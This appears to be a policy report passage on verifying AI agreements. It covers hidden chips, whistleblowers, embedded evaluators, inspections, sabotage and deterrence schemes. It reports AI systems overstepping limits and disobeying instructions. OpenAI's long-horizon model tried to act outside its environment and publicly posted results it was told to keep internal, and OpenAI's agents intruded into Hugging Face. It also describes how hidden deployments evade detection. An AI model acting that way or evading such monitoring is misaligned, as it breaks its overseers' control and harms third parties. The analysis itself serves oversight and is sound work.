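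Hidden chips' share of total computing power also depends on how many chips everyone else keeps. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that 100,000 hidden chips would give little advantage in Plan A but might give a large one after a complete halt that dismantled the chip industry, so a stricter agreement would need a more accurate count. Starting an agreement late would also increase the risk, because a hidden project could begin with much more capable models. The AI Futures Project expects lie detectors and better monitoring to settle the question by 2040, but those tools do not yet exist in a form that governments could rely on.

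### Combining weak evidence

Several unreliable methods can be fairly effective together. Suppose that in any year chip records have a 30 per cent chance of exposing a hidden project, power and equipment records a 20 per cent chance, and satellites a 10 per cent chance. If the methods are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.50.

Over three years, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.504³ ≈ 0.87. These percentages are invented, and no one has measured the real ones for a state that is trying to hide its chips and data centres.

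The detection methods are probably not independent, because one precaution can defeat several of them. If a government puts the chips in an existing data centre with spare power, it avoids new construction, new equipment orders and a new heat signal. In the worst case, the weaker methods would catch only projects that chip records had already exposed, so the combined chance of detection would be 30 per cent a year.

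The chances of detection in different years are not independent either. A project that escaped notice in its first year was probably well hidden and is likely to escape again. Suppose half of all projects are careless, with an 80 per cent chance of exposure each year, and half are careful, with a 19 per cent chance. The average chance of exposure in the first year is still about 50 per cent. Over three years, it rises to only 73 per cent, compared with 87 per cent if the years were independent, and more than half of the careful projects remain hidden.

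A 50 per cent chance of detection over a year, spread evenly, means only about a 6 per cent chance in the first month. That would hardly deter a government that needs a finished model for only a few weeks.

### Is chip tracking mass surveillance?

Several critics of Plan A called its chip rules "Orwellian" or a "global panopticon". Astral Codex Ten replies in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that the rules resemble those for controlled medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register with the government and accept inspections, and pharmacies record each sale in a database. This system annoys patients and doctors and sometimes causes shortages, but it has not turned the United States into a police state. An H100 costs about $40,000, so very few private individuals would have to register one.

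The essay also discusses whether the rules would have to cover phones and laptops. It cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world, too many to assemble secretly. Plan A suggests considering a cap on production of consumer devices, or a redesign of their chips so that they could not train AI, if production approached twice its current level.

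The comparison with medicines is convincing for counting chips. A register of serial numbers would not expose what people ask a model, and it seems reasonable to expect a few large companies to do the paperwork. But some controlled medicines still reach the black market, and society tolerates that because a stolen box of pills harms few people. Forty missing chips could run a dangerous model, so regulators would need to either control chips much more strictly than medicines or accept catching only large projects.

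Plan A also goes well beyond a register. The critic who asked whether *AI 2040* was actually a deal objects that governments could physically tap most AI traffic and read it as plain text. If most work and private advice eventually pass through AI systems, governments could see much of ordinary life. The critic says the plan reserves at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide for consumer services that promise to keep no records, compared with up to 100 billion without that promise. A co-author of Plan A replies that the plan would still work with much more private use, and that rival plans would concentrate power even further.

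The reply shows that governments could track chips without reading everyone's messages, but not that they would refrain from reading them once the equipment was in place. A narrower system could register chips and check their locations without tapping any traffic, which would answer most of the surveillance objection. It would find missing hardware, but inspectors would learn nothing about how people used the registered chips.

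The objection becomes harder to answer as dangerous models get smaller. Plan A would ban training new open-weight models after 2030, which Astral Codex Ten calls a real loss of freedom, but it would not include a search for copies of old ones. Scher and Thiergart note that governments might have to monitor even laptops if small models became capable of causing a catastrophe, and the comparison with pharmacies would then no longer hold.

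## Can insiders or outside effects reveal a hidden deployment?

Insiders and outside effects can expose a deployment that leaves almost no physical trace. Forty chips in an ordinary building may escape both a chip count and a satellite search, but someone has to install the model and give it work, and people elsewhere may feel the results. Such evidence matters even more when a known developer hides only its use of the model, because then there are no hidden chips to find.

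### What companies have revealed about internal use

Most public knowledge of internal use comes from the companies, usually late. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model built to work on its own for very long periods. About two months earlier, the company had announced that this model had disproved a conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, the model did things that OpenAI's tests had not predicted, such as trying to act outside the limits of its working environment. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on these failures, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging one action at a time. It then restored limited access, and staff had been using the model again for several weeks by the time OpenAI published this account.

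OpenAI reported all of this itself and gave no dates for the first internal use or the pause. In October it published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Mathematicians can check the proofs, so the manuscripts are firmer evidence of the model's ability than a company's own test scores. The manuscripts don't show when staff began using the model or what else it was used for.

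Anthropic has allowed more outside checking. From mid-August to late October 2026, METR examined the company's internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up its research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that METR identified. The first finished training in July, the second in August or September, and the third in September or October. When METR published its findings on 5 November, the first model had been finished for at least three months and was still unreleased.

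With these models included, scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could have argued that the rate had not changed, apart from one jump at Mythos.

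Other figures depend more on the company's word. Anthropic said in September that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models rated how much of the work Claude led. Staff who used the most capable internal model told METR they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That figure comes from interviews and informal polls. In May, METR (2026) had found that a similar staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

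Outside review can also correct a company's public account. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

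### Whistleblowers

If Halden, the imaginary company that reported its working model as "under evaluation", uses that model to write its software, many of its employees will know. Baker and colleagues point out that staff can report any kind of violation, including a false log entry, an undeclared job in a known data centre or a hidden site. To protect trade and state secrets, the researchers would limit whistleblowers to narrow, non-public reports to inspectors.

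Current law gives such employees some protection. California's SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the authorities that it is breaking the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. SB 53 would not protect an engineer who maintains Halden's servers, but California's general whistleblower law covers any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to a government agency. The European Union's general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and they also protect contractors and former employees.

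These laws work best when the breach is obvious. Halden's engineers may not know what the company told the regulator, or may sincerely believe their work is a long evaluation. Where the law allows undisclosed internal use, a person who reveals it has no breach to report and must instead show that the danger is serious. A clear definition of deployment would therefore help insiders as well as inspectors.

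A government project is a harder case, because the state that should protect the whistleblower is breaking the agreement. It could treat a report to foreign inspectors as treason. Other parties to the agreement could offer asylum, but a scientist would still have to get out of the country, probably with a family.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give independent evaluators access similar to that of its employees, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work. In November, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations.

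The terms differ a good deal. The table draws on Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with offices, company hardware and internal systems | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
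| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review of the risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, covering training, tests and internal use | Only agreed models, periods and questions, and only staff chosen by OpenAI |
| METR at OpenAI | Records and saved versions of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | In the first phase, only that run |
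| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with alignment tests and selected unreleased models | Cannot publish results about models used only internally |

The fourth organisation at OpenAI, Goodfire, studies the inner workings of models and reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Apollo must get a formal attestation from OpenAI before it publishes anything it learned from talking to employees, unless it can establish the point independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal. Readers would then know that something had been left out, but not whether it was a violation or a trade secret.

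METR's earlier study of research speed, which Anthropic arranged separately under broader redaction rights, shows how much evidence the public loses this way. The study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would have shown other developers how to go faster. Openness does have that drawback, but an outsider must now trust METR's judgement in place of Anthropic's.

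Whether evaluators could find a covert deployment depends on what they are looking for. Apollo's job is to check whether OpenAI's models work against their developers, not whether OpenAI uses them as it has declared. thezvi notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, and that the evaluators cannot read its internal Slack messages. He concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, recalls asking colleagues why the company was still negotiating over access that Altman had already promised.

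METR's position at Anthropic is stronger because six people who work in the building and use the internal systems could notice a model missing from the official list. But Anthropic set the boundaries, and a developer that wanted to hide a project could keep it on separate systems. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, no law required outside evaluations when the White House Accord was signed in late September. Kokotajlo told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal mandate would change this.

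Independence is also difficult in such a small field. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, has a separate business promoting Anthropic's products to companies. METR takes no payment for its work, but it has disclosed that free access to models gives it a reason to stay on good terms with developers, and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with developers' employees.

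### Asking the staff

Interviews can reveal what documents leave out, especially if inspectors question people separately and compare their answers. METR used interviews with key employees in its October 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report. For the 2026 study, it held about 15 interviews on topics agreed beforehand, which excluded the most sensitive ones.

The choice of interviewees matters as much as the number. Suppose one employee in ten at Halden knows that the company is hiding the model's real use, and each of those has a 20 per cent chance of letting it slip when questioned. Each interview with a randomly chosen employee has a 2 per cent chance of exposing Halden. The chance rises to about 26 per cent with 15 interviews and about 87 per cent with 100. If Halden picked the interviewees, the chance could be close to zero. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews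 with staff, which would protect employees who say something their managers dislike.

Staff may still worry about their jobs. thezvi reports that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers who worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside collaboration. He thinks the firings could discourage others from talking to evaluators, but he does not judge whether OpenAI was justified.

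Written questions are a weaker tool. According to Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter by a METR researcher, METR had to justify each question to the companies in advance when it prepared an earlier report on the risk of losing control of AI, and lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. A friend of the researcher compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owner whether any doors might be unlocked.

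### Research papers and spies

In early 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He inferred that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. A sudden silence from AI researchers would be less informative, because the leading companies already keep many of their methods secret.

The newsletter's author favours the opposite arrangement, proposed in Plan A, in which outsiders could see nearly everything an AI researcher sees. Checking whether a developer followed a rule would then be almost trivial, and competitors' researchers would have the knowledge and the motive to complain. She acknowledges that companies would lose very valuable secrets and that the United States would lose much of its lead over China. Openness would expose misuse inside participating laboratories, but it would not expose a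 project that never joined the system.

For such a project, governments would turn to espionage, which needs no consent from the other side. But a human source can give false information. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American government told the UN Security Council about mobile biological weapons laboratories, relying heavily on an Iraqi defector who had invented them. Vladimir Pasechnik's account of the Soviet biological weapons programme was true. In both cases, though, a foreign government had little evidence beyond one man's word and whatever its own agencies could confirm.

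Another risk of spying on AI projects is that an agent with enough access to confirm that a forbidden model exists may also be able to copy its weights. The spying government would then have the model too, and the inspected state could reasonably suspect that getting the model was the aim all along.

### Small, loyal and automated teams

Every channel that relies on people is less likely to reveal a hidden deployment when fewer people know about it. The table shows the chance of at least one report in a year if each insider decides independently whether to report.

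| Insiders | Each has a 1 per cent chance a year | Each has a 0.1 per cent chance a year |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 99 per cent | 39 per cent |
| 50 | 39 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 5 | 5 per cent | 0.5 per cent |

Choosing loyal staff makes each person less likely to report, and dividing the work so that few people understand its purpose reduces the number of insiders. The Soviet biological weapons programme did both, and its staff worked several hundred thousand person-years before Pasechnik defected. Most of them knew only a small part of the programme, but even the right-hand column is probably far too optimistic for a police state.

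How quickly insiders report also matters. If 500 insiders each have a 1 per cent chance of reporting in a year, the chance that at least one reports in the first month is only about 34 per cent.

Training a frontier model takes many specialists, so a large secret training project would have many potential witnesses. Running a finished model on 40 chips might take only a few technicians. Automation could shrink both groups. If AI agents replaced 450 people in a team of 500, the chance of a report within a year would fall from 99 to 39 per cent in the left-hand column. METR was told that AI still speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, but it also saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. The agents could not be relied on to report in place of the missing people, because whoever holds a model's weights can train it not to.

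### Effects that outsiders can notice

Even if no insider talks, a hidden project may affect people outside it. It may contact other computers, open accounts, publish ideas or try to influence opinion. But to uncover the project this way, outsiders have to notice the effect, recognise AI as the cause, and trace it to an operator.

In a case on the discussion site Reddit, the second step failed. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to write comments on r/changemyview, a forum with nearly four million members who invite others to challenge their opinions. The forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI comments, but the researchers' accounts posted more than 1,000 of them, some in the voices of invented people such as a trauma counsellor. Members replied without realising that they were arguing with a machine. Reddit detected that many of the accounts were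 fake, but this did not expose the experiment. The researchers told the moderators about it in March, and the moderators told the members on 26 April.

The subjects of this experiment therefore learned of it only because the operators chose to reveal it, which a political campaign or an intelligence service would have had no reason to do. According to the researchers' unpublished draft, the comments were several times as likely to change someone's mind as those written by people. If that is right, the comments had a large effect on their readers without the readers noticing it.

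Computer intrusions are easier to notice because the victim has records to examine. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI established that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI had reason to admit what had happened. A hostile operator would have denied it, and outside investigators might have needed much longer to identify who was responsible.

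One discovery can lead to others. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a wave of further admissions after the Hugging Face case, including one about an Australian government website. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general said that the Hugging Face case was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". He still has to prove this in court, but a lawsuit can force a company to hand over records that no outside effect would have revealed.

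Scientific output is a less reliable sign of a hidden deployment. The long-horizon model whose use OpenAI paused had worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to share its results only on the company's Slack, but it posted them publicly. The company quickly withdrew the post, but several contestants had already seen the method, which was credited in a series of later records. Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the contest, set one of those records. The accident showed experts an unreleased model's work, but a clever training method could equally have come from a person or a public model.

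A secret operator can also choose what to publish and when. Suppose Halden's programmers suddenly produce five times as much software. Competitors might suspect a powerful internal model, but Halden could have bought a better public one. As AI use spreads, high output from a small staff will be weaker evidence of a forbidden deployment.

### Which signs come early enough?

An insider can report a project before anyone has used the model, so insider reports are the only channel here that could prevent the first harm from a deployment hidden on undeclared computers. Evaluators inside a cooperative company could do the same. Outside effects appear only after the system has acted on the world, and whether that is too late depends on the type of harm. The delays in the table are rough judgements based on the cases above.

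| Sign | Likely delay | Early enough for |
|---|---|---|
| Insider's report | From days to many years, or never | Any harm, if it comes before the use |
| Evaluator finds an undeclared model | Weeks or months after evaluators arrive | A slow build-up of capability at a known company |
| Network intrusion | Days for the victim, longer to identify the operator | Stopping later attacks |
| Fake accounts and persuasion | Months, or never | The later part of a long campaign |
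| Unusual research or business output | Months or years | Perhaps a long race for economic or military advantage |

If a persuasion campaign goes unnoticed for four months, it could be over before an election, although governments could still act against one meant to run for years. A hidden research project might need a year or more to gain a decisive lead, which gives insiders and competitors some time. If a model designs a pathogen or breaks widely used encryption, the first effect outsiders notice may be the epidemic or the theft itself.

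## What should follow a suspected breach?

Most signs of a covert deployment also have innocent explanations. In an earlier example, inspectors at a data centre with 10,000 chips could not account for 12,000 chip-hours a day. The operator might be running a forbidden model, or a meter might be faulty. Inspectors could ask for an explanation, search the site, declare a breach or call for a penalty. If the operator is innocent, each step does more damage than the one before, so each needs stronger evidence.

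### How sure should a government be?

Let *p* be the chance that a breach is real, *F* the harm from taking a step against an innocent party, and *M* the harm from failing to take it against a guilty one. On average, taking the step does less harm than holding back when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

A mistaken question does little harm. If *F* is a hundredth of *M*, a 1 per cent chance of a breach justifies asking. If a mistaken air strike would do four times as much harm as a missed breach, a government should be more than 80 per cent sure before it attacks. In the earlier example of imperfect monitoring, the chance of cheating rose to 46 per cent after one alarm and to 93 per cent after a second, independent alarm. One alarm would therefore justify a question and perhaps an inspection, but a strike would require both alarms.

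Technical experts can estimate *p*, but *F* and *M* are political judgements. A government that expects a hidden project to end in human extinction might think a missed breach a hundred times as bad as a mistaken strike, and would then attack even if it put the chance of a breach at only 1 per cent. A rival that knew this would have reason to fear an attack even while it complied. But a government that waits for near-certainty may not reach it until the system has already done damage.

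### Questions and inspections

The fullest procedure is in MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

| Step | Who decides | Evidence required | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for an explanation | Any member | A concern | Acknowledgement within 36 hours, answer within five days |
| Challenge inspection, at short notice | The executive council, by consensus | "Credible information" | Access within 24 hours of the council's decision |
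| Finding of a breach, and penalties | The executive council | No stated standard | No stated deadline |
| Sabotage or military action | Any member, on its own | "Credible evidence" of work towards superintelligence | Council review afterwards |

If a government waits for an answer before requesting an inspection, the answer and the access can take up to six days in total, plus the time the council needs to decide. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for the answer alone. MIRI chose shorter deadlines hoping that governments would wait for a ruling before using force.

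The council is the weak point because the United States and China would each have a veto, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Article III of an earlier version of the treaty, in *If Anyone Builds It*, required only a majority vote. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further, since its council can stop a requested inspection only if three-quarters of the members vote against it. A rule like that would make false accusations easier, but it would also prevent a suspected country from blocking an inspection with its vote alone.

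The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. If monitors check 500 suspicious buildings in a country once a year, and 5 per cent of the compliant ones raise an alarm, the false alarms alone could call for about 25 inspections. Monitors would have to settle most alarms by asking questions, and a government with something to hide could try to use up the quota with decoys.

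During the 24 hours before inspectors get access, officials from another member may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. This would make it hard to remove several hundred servers, but the operator could erase a model in minutes, so inspectors might find the chips without learning what they had run. Under the MIRI draft, finding the chips would still be enough to establish a breach if they formed an undeclared cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents. A smaller cluster is legal, so inspecting one might not prove anything.

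### Force on a lower standard than inspection

If the council finds a breach, it can order closer monitoring, require the violator to give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls "Protective Actions". These include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, members must first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. A member that attacks must publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, limit harm to civilians, and stop once the threat is gone.

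However, a member does not need permission to attack. According to MIRI's summary of the article, the council judges afterwards whether the action was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted. The United States would therefore need China's consent to inspect a Chinese building, but could bomb the same building based on its own assessment of the evidence. The United States could presumably also veto a finding that the attack was unjustified.

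MIRI defends this by arguing that states will act on threats to their survival whatever a treaty says, and that clear terms make the threat of attack a better deterrent and harder to abuse. The draft also has a clause under which members would not treat a measured attack as a provocation. A nuclear-armed state would probably not honour that clause if its data centres had just been bombed.

The several precedents MIRI cites had mixed results. Stuxnet, a cyberweapon reportedly built by the United States and Israel, destroyed many of Iran's enrichment centrifuges in 2010, but both countries still bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. North Korea kept its weapons programme despite sanctions. The 1998 bombing of Iraq, a response to the obstructed inspections that Coe and Vaynman describe, came after Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes.

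The response can work only if other states find the project before it produces a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there may be little time to do so, because a state that keeps its chips could break out of the agreement quickly. If the world had dismantled its chips and chip factories, rebuilding them might take a decade or more. The draft allows for less warning so that people can keep using existing AI, and it depends on strong verification and governments' willingness to act.

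Protective Actions also cover only work towards superintelligence. If a state secretly used an existing model to attack a rival's power grid, the rival would have to rely on the ordinary law of self-defence.

### Computers within a rival's reach

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, would deliberately make each country's data centres vulnerable to the other. According to Forethought, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted "continue" messages from the other. If either country broke the deal, the other could cut off the messages and destroy the data centres. 80,000 Hours explains that only computing power added since the deal would be at risk.

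How long monitors have to detect cheating depends on where it happens. A project on hidden chips would be slow. In the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the plan estimates that it would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power the leading companies had before the deal, so monitors might have years to find it. But destroying the violator's declared data centres would punish the state without stopping the hidden project.

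A breach inside the declared data centres could move much faster. Forethought uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much computing power makes an AI-driven burst of progress five times as fast. On that estimate, a year's progress would take about two weeks by 2033, after a hundredfold increase in computing power, and less than a day by 2040. A reader commenting on the essay replies that some experiments take a fixed time however many chips are available. If a tenth of the year's work could not be sped up, the year's progress would still take at least 36 days. Either way, a monitor that needs several days to recognise a breach could be too late, because the violator might copy its weights and methods elsewhere before losing its data centres.

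Forethought's greatest doubt is whether the injured country would carry out the threat. Under nuclear deterrence, each side has to hold back, but here China would have to destroy American data centres knowing that the United States would probably destroy China's in return. Chip factories and robots would be destroyed too, and with them most of the economy that both countries had built since the deal. China would also lose ground relative to the United States. In Plan A's projection for 2040, China has more than half as much computing power as the United States, but it would have only a tenth as much if nothing survived except both countries' stored older chips.

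*AI 2040 is it actually a deal* raises the opposite worry, that a country might destroy the data centres for reasons unrelated to a breach. China might do so if it thought its economy depended less on chips than America's did. It also points out that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas a dangerous burst of AI progress might be visible only to a panel of experts who often disagree. Plan A has no procedure for settling such a disagreement. In its story, a training practice becomes unacceptable when most nations, weighted by bargaining power, consider it unsafe.

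A co-author replies that open research and mutual vulnerability would be a large improvement on the current situation, even if governments have to handle disputes case by case, and that the group would adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one. That is a fair answer to critics who prefer an unrestricted race. But a government deciding whether to put its data centres within a rival's reach would want to know beforehand what counts as a breach.

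The host countries might not agree. Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes a sceptic who can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres placed there because Canada was easy to attack. Zvi doesn't think this is an especially hard part of the plan if the economics work out.

### Sabotage without a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a different kind of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state makes a bid for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project, for example by secretly corrupting a training run or, at the extreme, bombing the data centre. Each state decides for itself what counts as a bid for dominance and how much evidence it needs.

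A government could act on weaker evidence for secret sabotage than for a strike, because a mistake may only waste some of the victim's AI training, without killing anyone. But the victim may not recognise the damage as a warning, or may mistake an ordinary fault for sabotage and retaliate against a rival.

A saboteur needs to know where the project is and reach it before training ends. That may be feasible for a large cluster whose location is known. Sabotage is poorly suited to stopping the covert use of a finished model on 40 chips, because the target is small and there may be only days to find it.

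According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, critics at the research organisations MIRI, RAND and IAPS object that rivals may not be able to observe each other's progress, that nobody has defined the red lines, and that sabotage could escalate. They also doubt that AI is enough like nuclear weapons for the same logic to apply. Supporters reply that MAIM describes the situation states are already in, and that it could provide a basis for cooperation and verification. If states are already in that situation, better monitoring would be valuable even without a treaty, because it would make mistaken sabotage less likely.

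### Officials who explain the evidence away

All three responses depend on someone deciding what the evidence means. An official who negotiated the agreement, promised the public that it was working, or approved the suspected site can honestly come to believe that the missing chip-hours are an accounting error. According to Zvi, one of the failures Plan A itself considers is that officials might approve flawed safety cases, the documents in which a developer argues that its system is safe.

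Defenders of Plan A can answer that it relies on incentives rather than officials' honesty, since a state that cheated would lose its newest computers. But the incentive works only if the rival's officials recognise the breach and are willing to act on it.

The MIRI draft has a partial remedy. Its technical body must give everything it learns to both the American and Chinese governments, and each government also does its own verification. Neither government could therefore suppress a finding that the other took seriously. This helps less if both want to preserve the agreement and so prefer the innocent explanation.

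An agreement could also limit officials' discretion by setting the early steps in advance. For example, if more than 1 per cent of a site's chip-hours remained unexplained for three days, inspectors would visit automatically unless an official gave written reasons against it. A visit would do little harm if the alarm turned out to be false.

Forethought raises the possibility of going much further and letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. That would remove the hesitation but make every error far more harmful. If such a system checked for violations once an hour and gave a false alarm in one in a million checks, the chance of at least one mistaken attack within ten years would be about 8 per cent.

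### Companies, states and copied weights

A company is the easiest violator to deal with because a government can force it to give access. Under the MIRI draft, national authorities would look for undeclared chips using sales records, interviews with data-centre technicians and police investigations, while international inspectors watched. If a regulator suspected the imaginary company Halden of hiding its use of a model, it could order a pause of a few days and read the logs.

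A low standard of proof is tolerable for a reversible order if the company can challenge it quickly. In June 2026 the American government kept Fable 5 off the market for 19 days without publishing its evidence. Anthropic lost money and its reputation suffered, but officials could reverse the order. Permanent closure or criminal charges should require much stronger proof, weighed by a court.

A state suspected of a breach can refuse entry to inspectors, and no police force can compel it to let them in. It may also claim that a company acted without its permission. Under the MIRI draft, each government is responsible for what happens in its territory, so other governments can ask it to close the site, admit inspectors and prosecute those responsible. Its claim about the company becomes more believable if it does all three, while delay increases suspicion, although Iraq's record shows that a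 government can obstruct inspectors for reasons other than hiding a breach.

Once a model's weights have been copied, no response can restore the earlier position. Bombing a data centre destroys only the copies inside it. If ten copies exist and investigators have an independent 90 per cent chance of finding each, they have only about a 35 per cent chance of finding all ten. Punishing the thief may deter future thefts, but it does not recover the stolen weights.

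Governments would then have to limit what the remaining copies could do. They could warn the operators of vulnerable networks, speed up security fixes, tighten controls on the materials needed for biological weapons, and watch rented computing power for signs of the model. These measures need little proof of who took the weights, so governments could start them at the first credible report of a theft.
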